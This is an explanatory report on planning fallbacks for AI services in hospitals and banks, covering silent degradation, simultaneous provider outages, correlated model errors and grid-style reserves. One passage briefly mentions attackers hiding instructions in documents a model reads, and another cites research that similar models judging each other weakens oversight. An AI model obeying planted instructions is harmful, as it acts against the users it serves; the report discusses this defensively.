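Shelby gives the example of a model that decides on loans. The lender gradually moves into a new group of customers who differ from the people in the model's training data. The model scores every application on time, and all the availability measures look normal, but its decisions fit the new customers less and less well. Under a rule that limits only downtime, this would never count as a failure. The same thing can happen suddenly if the provider changes the underlying model.

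*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three separate infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. One bug, which began on August 5, sent 0.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different purpose. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers caused more requests to go to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31.

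Anthropic's engineers took weeks to find the causes. Their standard tests had missed the decline users were reporting, and the three bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware. Most requests still received normal answers, so an individual customer would have seen occasional, unpredictable drops in quality. A hospital could not have detected these by checking that the service was running.

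A contingency plan for silent degradation has to cover past decisions as well as new ones. An outage has a known starting time and doesn't affect earlier records. When a system degrades silently, the planner has to assume that it has been wrong for some unknown period and that staff have already acted on its answers. The lender would need to find and review loans it had approved weeks earlier while processing new applications by hand. A drill that only switches the model off would leave out this review, which may be the larger job.

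Shelby describes other failures that do not look like outages. Identical inputs can produce different outputs, so investigators may be unable to reproduce a fault. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that the model reads. An AI system that can act by itself may repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone intervenes. A backup that takes over only when the first system stops responding would not start in any of these cases. The service needs some other way to detect them, and the longer detection takes, the later a standby can help.

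### Three services fail on one morning

Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester, quoted in ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, recommends using several models along with fallback procedures and continuity plans. Adding a provider is usually much easier than training staff to work without AI, but whether it provides redundancy depends on how often providers fail together, as three of the largest did on September 3, 2026.

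Most of the times below come from the companies' status pages and statements. All are in Pacific Time and some are approximate.

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 6:26 | Anthropic begins investigating errors in several Claude models |
| 6:30 | Grok's outage begins |
| 6:41 | Anthropic identifies the cause of its errors |
| 7:43 | A routing error stops some people from using ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex |
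| 8:17 | OpenAI applies a fix, but errors later rise again |
| 8:25 | Claude partly recovers |
| 9:16 | Claude's disruption ends |
| 9:55 | OpenAI's incident ends |
| 10:05 | SpaceXAI reports that it has fixed Grok |

The Claude times come from copies of Anthropic's notices in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) and Cornelißen's *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (2026). Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times of OpenAI's routing error and describes the later rise in errors. OpenAI's trouble ended at 9:15 according to ITPro, but at 9:55 according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026). All three services were therefore in trouble together for at least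 34 minutes and at most about an hour and a half. Many users could still get through during that time, since Anthropic and OpenAI reported higher error rates rather than a complete stop.

Nobody has established a shared cause, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that no company has linked the incidents. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to its "compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and OpenAI blamed a routing error. According to ITPro, the cloud platforms AWS, Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime that day, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were running normally.

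The case for a link between the Claude and Grok failures is still fairly strong. Anthropic rents computing capacity in Memphis, and the two services began to fail within minutes of each other. Even if Claude had a new incident every day at a random time, the chance of it starting within ten minutes of Grok's would be about one in 70. But Anthropic also uses other companies' data centres, and it has never said that the problem was in Memphis.

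ChatGPT's failure is easier to explain as a coincidence. It began more than an hour later, and Epoch AI does not list OpenAI as a user of either Memphis site. If Claude is unavailable 0.95 percent of the time and ChatGPT 0.36 percent, and their failures are unrelated, they should overlap by a little over four minutes in every 90 days. Because outages come in blocks, in practice the two might overlap for about half an hour once every two years, which could easily account for a morning like September 3.

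Users moving between services may explain part of it. ITPro reports that some people on X suggested Claude and Grok users had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. Something similar may have happened in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all had trouble on the same day. A surge in requests put Perplexity's site over capacity, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024).

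The evidence from September is weaker. OpenAI described a routing error, which extra traffic might expose but need not cause. Google never officially reported Gemini as down, but users complained about it from about 7:45 to 8:15, almost exactly the period of ChatGPT's routing error. This is consistent with many ChatGPT users switching to Gemini, though some people may have reported the wrong service.

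A surge of this kind matters even if it played no part in September. In the earlier example of three power lines, the loss of one line similarly pushed its load onto the other two. A hospital that tests its backup provider on a normal day learns whether it can switch, but if the main provider fails, thousands of other customers will try to switch at the same moment, and the backup may slow down or turn some away. The hospital would need a contract that reserves capacity, much as a grid operator holds generation in reserve, and would have to ask whether the provider had promised the same capacity to anyone else.

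Cornelißen argues that the most independent AI backup is a model on the organisation's own hardware. A hospital that had downloaded a model could keep using it through a provider outage or a surge, and nobody could withdraw the copy remotely. But a government could still make it illegal to use, and the model might make the same mistakes as the one it replaced.

### Models that make the same mistakes

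Two models run in separate buildings under separate contracts can still both be wrong about the same patient. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time.

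Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

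The 60 percent figure applies only when both models are wrong, and it doesn't measure how often that happens. Suppose a hospital has two models assess each patient and sends any disagreement to a doctor. If both models are wrong about 100 patients and give the same wrong answer for 60 of them, those 60 aren't sent to a doctor. The number of such patients could still fall as models improve, because better models make fewer mistakes.

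Test questions may also make the agreement look stronger than it would be in practice. People who write multiple-choice questions deliberately include tempting wrong answers, which attract every model. Hospital and bank staff seldom choose from a list like that. The tested models are also well behind current ones. The trend towards similar mistakes suggests that newer models are no more independent, but a service would need to measure this on its own cases.

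Software engineers had the same problem long before language models. Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs separately from one specification, then ran every program on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Language models have more in common than those students did, because providers train them on much of the same text.

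### Calculating the effect of a shared weakness

Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much common-cause failures reduce the value of a backup. The nuclear industry began using it in the 1970s for duplicate safety equipment. In the model, two systems each fail with probability p. A fraction of those failures, β (beta), comes from causes that disable both systems at once, and the rest happen independently.

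The probability of a shared failure is then βp. The probability that one system fails for its own reasons is (1-β)p, and the probability that both do so at the same time is the square of that. Adding the two gives:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1-β)p)²

Suppose each of two providers is unavailable 1 percent of the time, so p = 0.01, and a tenth of the failures are shared, so β = 0.1. Shared failures contribute 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and independent failures contribute 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, about eleven times the 0.0001 that a planner would get by assuming independence. Over a year, the service would have no AI for about nine and a half hours instead of 53 minutes.

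| Share of failures in common (β) | Chance that both are down | Hours per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 27 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 88 |

Even at β = 0.01, shared causes account for half the time without AI. At β = 0.1, they account for more than 90 percent, so reducing failures specific to either provider would help very little. Adding a third provider with the same shared weakness would cut the time without AI by only about 40 minutes a year, because whatever disabled the first two would usually disable the third as well. Moving one provider to a different data centre might help much more.

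Nobody appears to have measured β for AI providers. A service could estimate it from several years of status records by finding how much of the first provider's downtime coincided with the second's and subtracting the overlap expected by chance. September 3 is a single event, which is not enough for an estimate, and the values engineers usually use for duplicate hardware, often between 1 and 10 percent, may not apply to AI. Past records would also not include kinds of events that have not yet happened, such as an order that covers every advanced model.

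Outages and wrong answers need separate values of β. Two providers that share no equipment could have a β close to zero for outages and a high β for wrong answers. A planner who used the outage figure for both would badly overestimate the protection against silent degradation.

The formula can also be used to compare a second model with a non-AI fallback. Suppose staff using paper forms and fixed rules fail to keep the service going one time in ten when the AI is lost, for reasons unrelated to the AI. The chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. This is slightly lower than the chance with a second provider at β = 0.1, even though the provider works 99 percent of the time and the staff only 90 percent. A less reliable fallback that fails independently can therefore protect the service as well as a more reliable one that shares a weakness with the main system.

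### When another model is enough

A second model is enough of a backup if the service can safely stop for as long as both models might be unavailable, and if someone is likely to catch a mistake made by both models before it does serious harm. Otherwise, the service needs a fallback that doesn't use AI.

A program that drafts a doctor's notes passes both, because the doctor can write the notes later and reads the draft before signing it. A bank's assistant for general customer questions would probably pass too, as long as customers with urgent problems can still reach a person.

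Emergency triage fails the first test because patients keep arriving while both models are down. Screening payments for signs of crime also fails, because the bank would have to hold every payment or let them all through unchecked, and customers could not go without payments for 19 days. A shared mistake would also be hard to catch, since nobody normally rechecks a payment that two models have cleared. These services need people or fixed rules that can deliver at least the minimum service level, even if the work is slower and less accurate.

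The planner may still want a second model, which can take over within minutes and spare the staff from being called in for every short outage. Suppose again that the two providers have a β of 0.1 and that the staff fail one time in ten. The chance of losing both providers and the staff at once is then about 0.0001, or just under an hour a year. That is roughly what the planner would have expected from two fully independent providers.

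The calculation holds only if the non-AI fallback is separate from the AI. Fixed rules that run in the same cloud region as the model will fail when that region does, and nurses cannot open patient records if the login service they share with the model is down. The planner has to check how each event on the list would affect the fallback as well.

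## Sizing a standby that can take over in time

A non-AI fallback protects people only if its standby, the staff and equipment held ready to run it, can start soon enough and do enough of the work. Grid operators face the same problem when they lose a power plant. They keep several kinds of reserve because the fastest ones run out and slower-starting, longer-lasting ones have to take over.

### How a grid replaces a lost power plant

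When a large plant trips, customers keep using as much electricity as before. Inertia makes up the shortfall for the first moments, while the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. It acts without any signal or decision, but it can only slow the fall.

Automatic frequency response stops the fall in frequency. Most generators have a governor, a device that raises output when frequency drops, as NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) explains. The equivalent reserve in continental Europe typically acts within 30 seconds, according to ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026). The frequency then holds steady a little below its target of 50 hertz, because the governors add power only while the frequency is low.

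A slower reserve brings the frequency back to its target. In Europe, a control computer measures the imbalance every 4 to 10 seconds and sends signals to power plants to change their output. Operators can also call up more plants by hand. As this power arrives, the governors reduce their response and the fast reserve becomes available for the next loss. North American operators use spinning reserve, which comes from generators running below full output, and can also start idle plants.

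Customers can also provide reserve, because cutting demand by 100 MW balances the grid as effectively as generating another 100 MW. NERC's definition of supplemental reserve, reproduced in PS-Wiki's *Operating Reserve* (2025), includes load that operators can fully remove within the recovery period. A hospital that can quickly postpone routine appointments has a similar reserve.

### How large the reserve has to be

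NERC's reference document explains the basic rule with a water company. If the company runs its own system and wants to keep its tanks full, it needs standby pumps that can match its largest running pump. NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* requires the same of balancing authorities, the organisations that match electricity supply and demand in each area. Each must identify its most severe single contingency and prepare at least that much contingency reserve. If that contingency is a loss of 1,200 MW, the authority needs at least 1,200 MW of reserve, even if most of its plants are much smaller and the largest one rarely fails.

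The standard also gives the authority 15 minutes after a large loss to bring its area back into balance, or back to where it was if it was already short of power. The authority then has another 90 minutes to rebuild its reserve. NERC grades violations by how much of the required recovery the authority achieved. Achieving at least 90 percent but not all of it is the mildest breach, and achieving less than 70 percent is the most severe. The current version, BAL-002-3, dates from 2018 and still appears in *Reliability Standards*, a list that NBEUB, New Brunswick's energy regulator, updated in August 2026.

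The 15-minute deadline does not apply when several losses together exceed the most severe single contingency, but the authority still has to use its reserve, within the limits of the system. According to NERC's *Disturbance Control Performance* (2015), the drafters worried that requiring operators to activate every reserve after a larger event could have unintended consequences, so they left such events to other standards. A hospital could similarly state which loss its standby can cover and have a separate plan for anything worse.

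Continental Europe sizes its fast reserve for a single reference loss, which EU law sets at 3,000 MW for a grid that now stretches from Portugal to Ukraine and Turkey. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, told the System Operation European Stakeholder Committee (2025) that this covers the loss of two nuclear units. The countries share the reserve, and ENTSO-E lists an obligation of 516 MW for the French operator RTE in 2025, about a third of one such unit. If France ran its grid alone, it would need enough reserve to replace its largest reactor.

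Since January 2025, grid operators have used 3,000 MW as the starting point for calculating the reserve, instead of treating it as the result. *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025), published by Italy's energy regulator, ARERA, sets out the method. Operators simulate at least 200 years of operation minute by minute, combining random equipment failures with the frequency swings that electricity trading causes. If the frequency would breach its limits more than once in 20 simulated years, they add 100 MW and run the simulation again. In December 2025, the operators added the method to Regional Group Continental Europe's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019).

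ACER told the committee that the new method should raise the figure. Luca Guenzi, who represents turbine manufacturers on the committee, objected that the method leaves out stepwise losses of generation. Another member said that wind farms can lose a great deal of output over a few minutes. A hospital's calculations would have a similar gap if they left out the gradual decline of an AI system.

Few services have the records to run such a simulation for AI. The older rule, that the standby must cover the largest single loss, needs much less data and is a better starting point.

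### Carrying the layers over to people

*Mission-Critical AI* (Sardana, 2026), an opinion article by a financial technology engineer, recommends a similar sequence for AI. As uncertainty rises, the system should have less autonomy, then revert to fixed rules or hand control back to people. The article has no test results, but the sequence matches what each kind of fallback can do.

| Grid reserve | Counterpart in a critical service | Ready within | Main limit |
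| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inertia | Work that staff have already sorted and can carry on with | No delay | Runs out in minutes |
| Automatic frequency response | Fixed rules | Seconds | Crude decisions |
| Spinning reserve | Staff on shift who can leave other work | Minutes | Few people |
| Slower reserve | Staff on call | Hours | Slow to arrive |

Suppose a bank loses the AI that screens its payments. Fixed rules could immediately release small payments to people the customer has paid before and hold everything else. Analysts on shift would begin reviewing the held payments within minutes, starting with wages and other urgent ones. Analysts on call would arrive later and work through the rest. The rules would release some criminal payments and hold many legitimate ones, which is tolerable for an hour or two but not for a week.

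Each layer has to last until the next is working. Grid batteries have the same problem because they respond quickly but then run down. European regulators have not settled how long such reserves must be able to run during an alert, and in July 2026 they referred the decision to the EU agency (ACER, 2026). Staff called in at midnight who work until morning cannot also cover the day shift, so a loss that lasts weeks needs a rota as well as a call-out list.

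Staff on shift count as reserve only for the hours they can spare. A nurse fully occupied with patients adds nothing to a triage standby, just as a generator already at full output adds nothing to spinning reserve.

The standby has to cover the largest event on the contingency list, which may be bigger than the loss of any single tool. If one provider's failure disables triage, imaging and bed planning together, the hospital has to add up the extra work in all three and staff the total without counting the same nurse more than once.

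Sharing a standby between hospitals saves staff only if the hospitals lose their AI at different times. Suppose three hospitals each need five extra people during an outage. A shared pool of five is enough if only one hospital is affected, but if all three use the same model, one outage can affect them all, and they need 15. Europe's grid operators can share reserves because separate power plants seldom fail together.

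### Setting the minimum service level and the longest gap

Managers can set the minimum service level by sorting work according to how long each type can wait before someone is harmed. The minimum should cover all work that cannot wait until the AI is restored, and it should be based on a busy hour rather than an average one.

A hypothetical imaging department receives 60 scans an hour, of which 36 are urgent and 24 can wait until the next day. Its minimum service level is 36 scans an hour during an outage of a few hours, but close to 60 during an outage of 19 days, because the less urgent scans cannot wait that long. A service therefore needs several minimum levels, perhaps one for the first hours, one for the first days and one for anything longer.

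The grid's frequency limits also depend on time. In continental Europe, the frequency normally stays within 0.05 hertz of its target. After a disturbance it may briefly deviate by up to 0.8 hertz, but it must settle within 0.2 hertz. Operators then have 15 minutes from the disturbance to restore it. An emergency department could similarly accept a few minutes in which nobody sorts new patients, provided a nurse then starts with the sickest.

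The longest tolerable gap follows from the case that can wait least:

time to notice + time to decide + time to hand over + time to do the work ≤ time the case can wait

Suppose doctors need urgent scan results within 60 minutes, and a radiologist working without AI takes seven and a half minutes to read a scan. That leaves 52 and a half minutes for everything else. If the department takes 30 minutes to notice the failure and 10 to decide what to do, about 12 minutes remain for the handover and any queue. Radiologists who are two hours away cannot meet that deadline, so the department needs standby staff who are already in the building.

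A service also has to set a minimum level of accuracy. Shelby proposes that managers decide in advance how bad the answers may get before they treat the model as failed. The law already requires British financial firms to set limits on disruption, called impact tolerances.

### Noticing that the AI has failed

A protective relay measures the current on a power line directly. A short circuit typically raises the current to several times its normal level, and the relay can signal a circuit breaker to open within a few hundredths of a second. An AI outage is almost as easy to detect, because the answers stop arriving. Silent degradation is much harder, because someone has to know the correct answer to recognise that the AI's answer is wrong.

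Staff can send the AI test cases whose answers they already know. This takes minutes, can run automatically at night, and reveals large changes in the model. But a fixed set of test cases cannot show that the AI copes badly with a new group of patients. It can also miss a fault that affects only some requests. In August 2025, one fault at first sent 0.8 percent of requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. At that rate, there would have been a 45 percent chance that none of 100 test cases went to a wrong server. By the worst hour the share had reached 16 percent, and at least one of 20 test cases would almost certainly have gone to a wrong server.

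Checking a random sample of real cases covers the department's own patients. A radiologist reads each sampled scan without seeing the AI's answer, because it might influence the reading. These checks take much more staff time. A radiologist who reads eight scans an hour would spend 45 minutes of every hour checking six scans.

Some warning signs can be spotted without knowing the right answer. If the AI normally marks 60 percent of scans as urgent and one morning marks only 40 percent, either the patients or the model may have changed, so the drop justifies a closer look more than an immediate switch to the standby. Shelby recommends tracking changes in the inputs for the same reason, but notes that monitoring is much harder when an outside provider runs the model and can change it without notice.

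### How many checks it takes

Suppose the imaging AI is normally wrong on 2 percent of scans and a fault raises that to 6 percent. A department that checks a sample of scans has to decide what rates of false alarms and missed faults it will accept. A common choice is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power.

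If p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ the higher one, the usual approximation for the number of cases is:

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1-p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1-p₁))) / (p₁ - p₀))²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the 80 percent chance of detection. With error rates of 0.02 and 0.06, the formula gives about 116 cases. An exact calculation gives 131, because errors come in whole numbers. The department would raise the alarm if it found six or more errors among 131 scans.

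Large faults are much easier to detect than small ones. The first two rows below are exact and the last is approximate.

| Error rate rises from 2 percent to | Checked cases needed | Time at six checks an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 percent | 14 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 6 percent | 131 | 22 hours |
| 3 percent | about 1,400 | nearly 10 days |

During the 22 hours in the middle row, the department would handle about 1,310 scans, and the fault would add about 52 wrong answers. Test cases could shorten the delay if the fault affects them too. Otherwise the department has to check more scans or accept that it will catch only large faults quickly.

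### Weighing false alarms against switching late

With a new batch every 22 hours, the department would run about 400 tests a year, so a 5 percent false alarm rate would produce roughly 20 false alarms. Staff who switch to the fallback unnecessarily that often may start to ignore the alarm.

Raising the threshold from six errors to eight would reduce false alarms to about two a year. But each batch would then have only a 53 percent chance of detecting the rise to 6 percent, and the average delay would increase from about 27 hours to 41. Each real fault would produce about 34 more wrong answers before anyone acted.

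With a running tally, the department would not have to wait for a batch to fill up. The statistician E. S. Page published the method in 1954, and factories have long used it to monitor quality. To detect a rise in the error rate from 2 to 6 percent, the department would add about 26 points for each wrong answer and subtract one for each right answer, never letting the total fall below zero. A cluster of errors would then raise the alarm within a few checks. The department would still have to choose the alarm level, and a lower level would produce more false alarms.

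Whether to switch to the fallback depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the AI has failed, L the harm from relying on a failed AI for another hour, and F the harm from using the fallback for an hour when the AI is fine. Switching does less harm on average if p × L > (1-p) × F, or equivalently if p > F / (F + L). If relying on a failed AI is nine times as harmful as a needless switch, the department should switch once it thinks the chance of a fault is above 10 percent.

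L depends on how well the fallback works. If unaided radiologists misread 5 percent of scans, an AI whose error rate has risen to 6 percent is only slightly worse, and switching to the radiologists alone would also slow the work down. Operators should therefore compare the AI's performance with the fallback's, as well as with the AI's own past record.

The department can also respond in stages. After a first warning, it might check 30 scans an hour instead of six, which would fill a batch of 131 in under four and a half hours, and call in the standby while the AI is still running. If the alarm is false, the hospital pays for some overtime but no patient waits longer. Grid operators also prepare slow plants before they know they will need them.

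### Taking over from automation suddenly

People often do worse after a sudden handover than their normal skill would suggest. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened performance when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from presenting information to choosing what to do. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes this pattern with the lumberjack analogy, in which a taller tree falls harder. An AI that tells a nurse which patient to treat next would therefore be harder to replace at short notice than one that displays test results.

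In a driving simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 people took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control from automation when nothing was urgent. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. These times don't carry over to hospitals, where the work is slower and more complicated, but they show that people can take control well before they perform normally, and that a plan based on the average person will give the slowest people too little time.

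Handovers also tend to come at bad moments, because the conditions that make automation fail are often hard for people too. On June 1, 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. French investigators concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

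A handover can go better if the AI passes only some cases to people. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, describes an experiment in which ten people supervised simulated robots while playing a memory game. Under a method called ThriftyDAgger, the robots asked for help only when they faced an unfamiliar situation or seemed likely to fail. They completed more of their tasks than under the next-best method, and the people did better at the game. The study was small, and the method estimated the risk of failing the task, not of hurting someone. Still, the result suggests that an AI could send people its hardest cases during normal operation instead of leaving them to take over everything at once.

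The survey also concludes that a human takeover needs a defined transfer of control and a limit on the delay, and that an alert alone does not make a system safe. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) quotes a requirement that early warnings allow for the time people need to adjust to their new workload. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* cites research suggesting that automation may handle time-critical failures better, while people should take over most others. Fixed rules are therefore a sensible first layer when a system must respond within seconds.

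For a hospital, a defined transfer means deciding beforehand who can order the switch, who takes each job, and how staff learn which cases are still open. If the AI has been sorting the queue, staff also need to know whether to trust its order, because an urgent scan that the AI marked as routine could be at the bottom.

### The imaging department loses its AI

The hypothetical imaging department shows how these choices determine the number of staff. With AI, each radiologist reads 15 scans an hour, so four can handle all 60. A radiologist who has kept in practice at reading without it reads 10, so four can read 40, enough to cover the 36 urgent scans. Research on skill decay suggests that lack of practice can lower that rate. If it fell to eight, four radiologists could read only 32 of the urgent scans.

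| Situation | Scans read per hour | Left waiting each hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four radiologists with AI, 15 each | 60 | None |
| Four without AI, 10 each | 40 | 20 routine |
| Four without AI, 8 each | 32 | 4 urgent and 24 routine |
| Five without AI, 8 each | 40 | 20 routine |

Four radiologists are enough only if each can read at least nine scans an hour unaided. An auditor would need to measure that rate, because the staff list is the same in the second and third rows. At eight scans an hour each, the department covers 89 percent of its urgent scans, which would count as a "moderate" violation on NERC's scale.

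Suppose the rate is eight and the fifth radiologist is on call, two hours away. The four on shift read only urgent scans until that backlog is gone.

| Hours since the AI failed | Urgent scans waiting | Routine scans waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 (fifth radiologist arrives) | 8 | 48 |
| 3 | 4 | 72 |
| 4 | 0 | 96 |
| 8 | 0 | 176 |

At the worst point, a new urgent scan waits about 12 minutes while the eight ahead of it are read. This is well within a 60-minute deadline, so a two-hour recall looks acceptable. But if the handover stops all reading for the first 15 minutes, the backlog at two hours doubles to 16 scans and the wait doubles to 24 minutes.

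Even five radiologists will fall behind for a while in busy hours. If urgent scans arrive at random at an average of 36 an hour, more than 40 will arrive in over a fifth of all hours. The plan also assumes that staff can tell which scans are urgent without AI. They would need a simple rule from the first minute, such as reading scans from the emergency department first and then following the referring doctor's marking.

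When the AI returned after an eight-hour outage, the department would still have 176 routine scans to clear. Four radiologists with AI read 60 scans an hour, the same number that arrive, so they would never catch up. If the fifth radiologist stayed, the department could read 75 an hour and clear the backlog in almost 12 hours. A grid operator has 90 minutes to rebuild its reserve after recovering from a loss. The department needs a similar deadline, because a second outage during those 12 hours would begin with a backlog and tired staff.

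Putting the fifth radiologist on every shift would cost more but would remove the two-hour delay. While the AI works, that radiologist could check a sample of scans unaided, at eight an hour, which the other four have no time to do. If the AI fails, the radiologist stops the checks and joins the others within minutes. This is the closest equivalent to spinning reserve, since the radiologist is already at work on something that can wait.

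A silent fault could require far more people than an outage. If the department takes 22 hours to detect one, about 1,310 scans may need a second reading. At eight an hour, that is about 164 hours of work for one radiologist, on top of the new scans. One on-call radiologist could not handle that, so the department would have to decide which scans to reread first, probably those the AI had marked as normal and whose patients had gone home.

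## Restarting a service after everything has stopped

A standby can take over only if the rest of the service still works. If the logins, patient records and phones have failed along with the AI, the staff on call lack the tools they need to take over. Grid operators plan separately for a complete shutdown, because most power plants cannot start without electricity from other plants.

### How a black start works

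A large power plant has to run pumps, fans and control systems before it can generate anything, and it normally powers them from the grid. After a total blackout, operators begin with plants that need almost no power to start. A hydroelectric plant, for example, can open its water gates and start its generator with a battery or a small diesel engine.

FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), a joint study with NERC and the regional reliability bodies, defines the main terms. The plant that starts first, called the black-start unit, sends electricity along a cranking path, a section of the grid that operators can isolate from the rest, to the next-start unit. An island is any electrically separate part of the grid. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

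1. Operators open switches across the dead grid, so that the first plant does not have to supply every customer at once.
2. The black-start unit starts and holds a steady voltage and frequency by itself.
3. Operators energise the cranking path and start the next plant, which is usually larger.
4. They connect customers in small blocks and raise generation to match each block.
5. Once two islands are stable, operators match their voltage, their frequency and the timing of their cycles, then close a line between them.

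Reconnecting lines and customers in the wrong order can shut an island down again. A long line with no customers on it produces reactive power, which can raise the voltage enough to disconnect the plant feeding it. Plants that burn fuel also have a minimum stable output, so they need some customers soon after they start.

Connecting customers too quickly makes the frequency fall. The initial rate of fall is:

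rate = (ΔP × f₀) / (2 × H × S)

Here ΔP is the size of the new block, f₀ is the normal frequency and S is the combined rating of the running generators. H is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply their full output. Suppose an island has 100 MW of generators with an H of 4 seconds, running at 50 hertz. A 5 MW block makes the frequency fall by about 0.3 hertz a second, and a 30 MW block by about 1.9. Spain's automatic system starts cutting off customers at 49 hertz, so the generators would have about three seconds to respond to the small block but only half a second for the large one.

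A common rule of thumb limits each block of load reconnected to 5 percent of the generating capacity running in that isolated section of grid. In Portugal in 2025, operators began with blocks of about 5 MW and moved up to 10 and then 30, according to the research institute INESC TEC. A block can draw more power than expected because fridges and heaters that have been off for hours all switch on together.

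Rooftop solar panels cause the opposite problem, because they can start generating again once a line is live, and the extra power can destabilise a small island. Operators can neither see nor control most of these panels. ERRA (2026), an association of energy regulators, reports that small renewable generators were the last plants to reconnect after the Iberian blackout.

### The Iberian restoration

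After the blackout of April 28, 2025, Spain began restoring service mainly with power from France and Morocco, and added black starts of its own, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Portugal had to begin with two black-start plants because Spain, its only neighbour on land, was also without power. The times below are in Spanish local time and come mostly from ENTSO-E (2025) and the Spanish government (2025).

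| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:33 | Spain and Portugal lose power |
| 12:44 | A line from France brings voltage back to the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Morocco begins to support southern Spain |
| 13:35 | A second connection from France reaches Catalonia |
| 14:34 | The Moroccan supply disconnects and the southern island has to restart |
| 14:46 | All of Spain's nuclear plants have outside power for their essential equipment |
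| 16:11 | The first black-start plant in Portugal succeeds after failed attempts |
| 17:26 | The second Portuguese plant succeeds |
| 18:36 | Spain begins sending power to Portugal |
| 19:53 | The Catalan and Basque islands join |
| 00:22 | Portugal finishes restoring its transmission grid |
| About 04:00 | Spain finishes restoring its transmission grid |
| 07:00 | 99.95 percent of Spanish demand is back |

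Spain had voltage from outside the country within 11 minutes, while Portugal needed more than three and a half hours to get its first power plant running. Portugal still finished restoring power sooner, partly because its grid was much smaller and partly because of its connection to Spain. REN's *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025), a notice the Portuguese grid operator issued during the blackout, describes restoring the areas around two power plants first and preparing to supply hospitals, security forces and transport next.

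Spain's own black starts went less well. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports eight black-start islands operating by 15:30. But according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the expert panel's final report lists failed attempts in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. Neighbouring areas had to re-energise those regions. The Spanish government found that several plants required to start by themselves could not run stably until they received voltage from elsewhere.

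Uncontrolled renewable generation made some islands unstable. The transmission operators' own voice systems kept working, but those of some distribution companies and generators failed. Several distribution companies also could not operate substations remotely, even after voltage had returned, so they had to send crews by road.

The panel recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years, along with joint exercises for grid companies and large users. It also recommended that grid operators and key generators have at least 24 hours of voice and data links that do not depend on public telephone networks. That would have covered this blackout, which lasted up to 16 hours. In a draft, a Portuguese parliamentary group calls for hospitals and other critical sites to have at least 72 hours of their own energy supply, according to Lusa's *Working group calls for 72-hour energy autonomy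 after a blackout* (2026).

Portugal's energy regulator told REN to contract two more black-start plants. Lusa (2026) reports that Pedro Amaral Jorge, who leads the country's renewable energy association, objected that more of them make a restart harder to coordinate and might cause a new failure partway through. His objection has some weight, since Spain had many such plants and several failed. But Portugal had only two, and neither started at the first attempt. More plants would help if their operators also practised joining the islands together.

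### When each part needs the other to start

Some systems have no workable restart order. Gas-fired power plants need gas, but gas wells, processing plants and many pipeline compressors need electricity. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, utilities shedding load cut power to some gas facilities, which reduced the gas reaching power plants. FERC found that the Texas restart plan relies heavily on gas, both for black-start units and for the plants they start next.

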